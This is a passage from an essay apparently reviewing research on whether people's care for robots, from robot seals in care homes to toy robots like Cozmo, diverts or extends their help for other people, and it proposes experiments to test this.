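A machine can replace care for people in two ways. The daughter may give the seal attention she would have given her father, or the seal's company may keep him content, so that she feels free to stay at home. The second can happen even if she has no feeling for the seal. In the care home with a resident dog, the robot seal drew more residents into conversation, which is some evidence against replacement among the residents themselves. This finding doesn't show whether relatives visit less. To find out, researchers could record relatives' visits for some months before and after a seal arrives, and over the same period in a similar home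 without one.

### Whether caring for a machine affects help for people

Some research suggests that concern for one kind of being can extend to another. Manoli and Pauketat describe a 2016 study in which children aged five and seven who had a dog at home treated a robot dog better than other children did. They may have learned gentleness from the real dog, but families that keep dogs may also raise gentler children. Either way, the children's concern extended from an animal to a machine, whereas Midgley's argument requires care for a non-human to make people kinder to humans.

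Two other studies in the review do concern help for people. In one, people who had been hugged by a robot gave more to charities for humans. In the other, people who had dealt with a robot that helped humans gave more resources to others than people whose robot was less helpful. These results deserve attention because few studies in this field require participants to give anything up. But the participants had not looked after a machine. In the first study, the robot comforted them, and a good mood may have made them generous. In the second, the robot set an example. A robot that collected for charity might have a similar effect on people who felt no concern for it.

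According to Manoli and Pauketat, people who imagined a friendly encounter with a robot felt more positive about robots and were more willing to interact with one. In other experiments, Manoli and colleagues found that one AI's misconduct lowered opinions of other AIs. Both findings concern attitudes toward machines. They don't show whether people who come to feel warmer toward robots become more generous to other people, become less generous or stay the same.

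None of these experiments measured how much people helped one another after a period of caring for a machine. The five days with Cozmo come closest, but Cross and colleagues measured feelings, and playing with a toy is not quite looking after it. In Kim and McGill's work, people who had read about an assistant that seemed to respond to moods donated less, but they had not looked after one. A proper test would randomly assign carers either a machine that needed regular attention or one that needed none.

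The researchers would then have to record more than one kind of help. Suppose that after three months the carers with the demanding machine were more patient with their parents but spent two hours a week less with them. Their patience would support Midgley's view of compassion, while the lost time would support the diversion view. Neither a charity donation at the end of the experiment nor an empathy questionnaire would reveal these changes.
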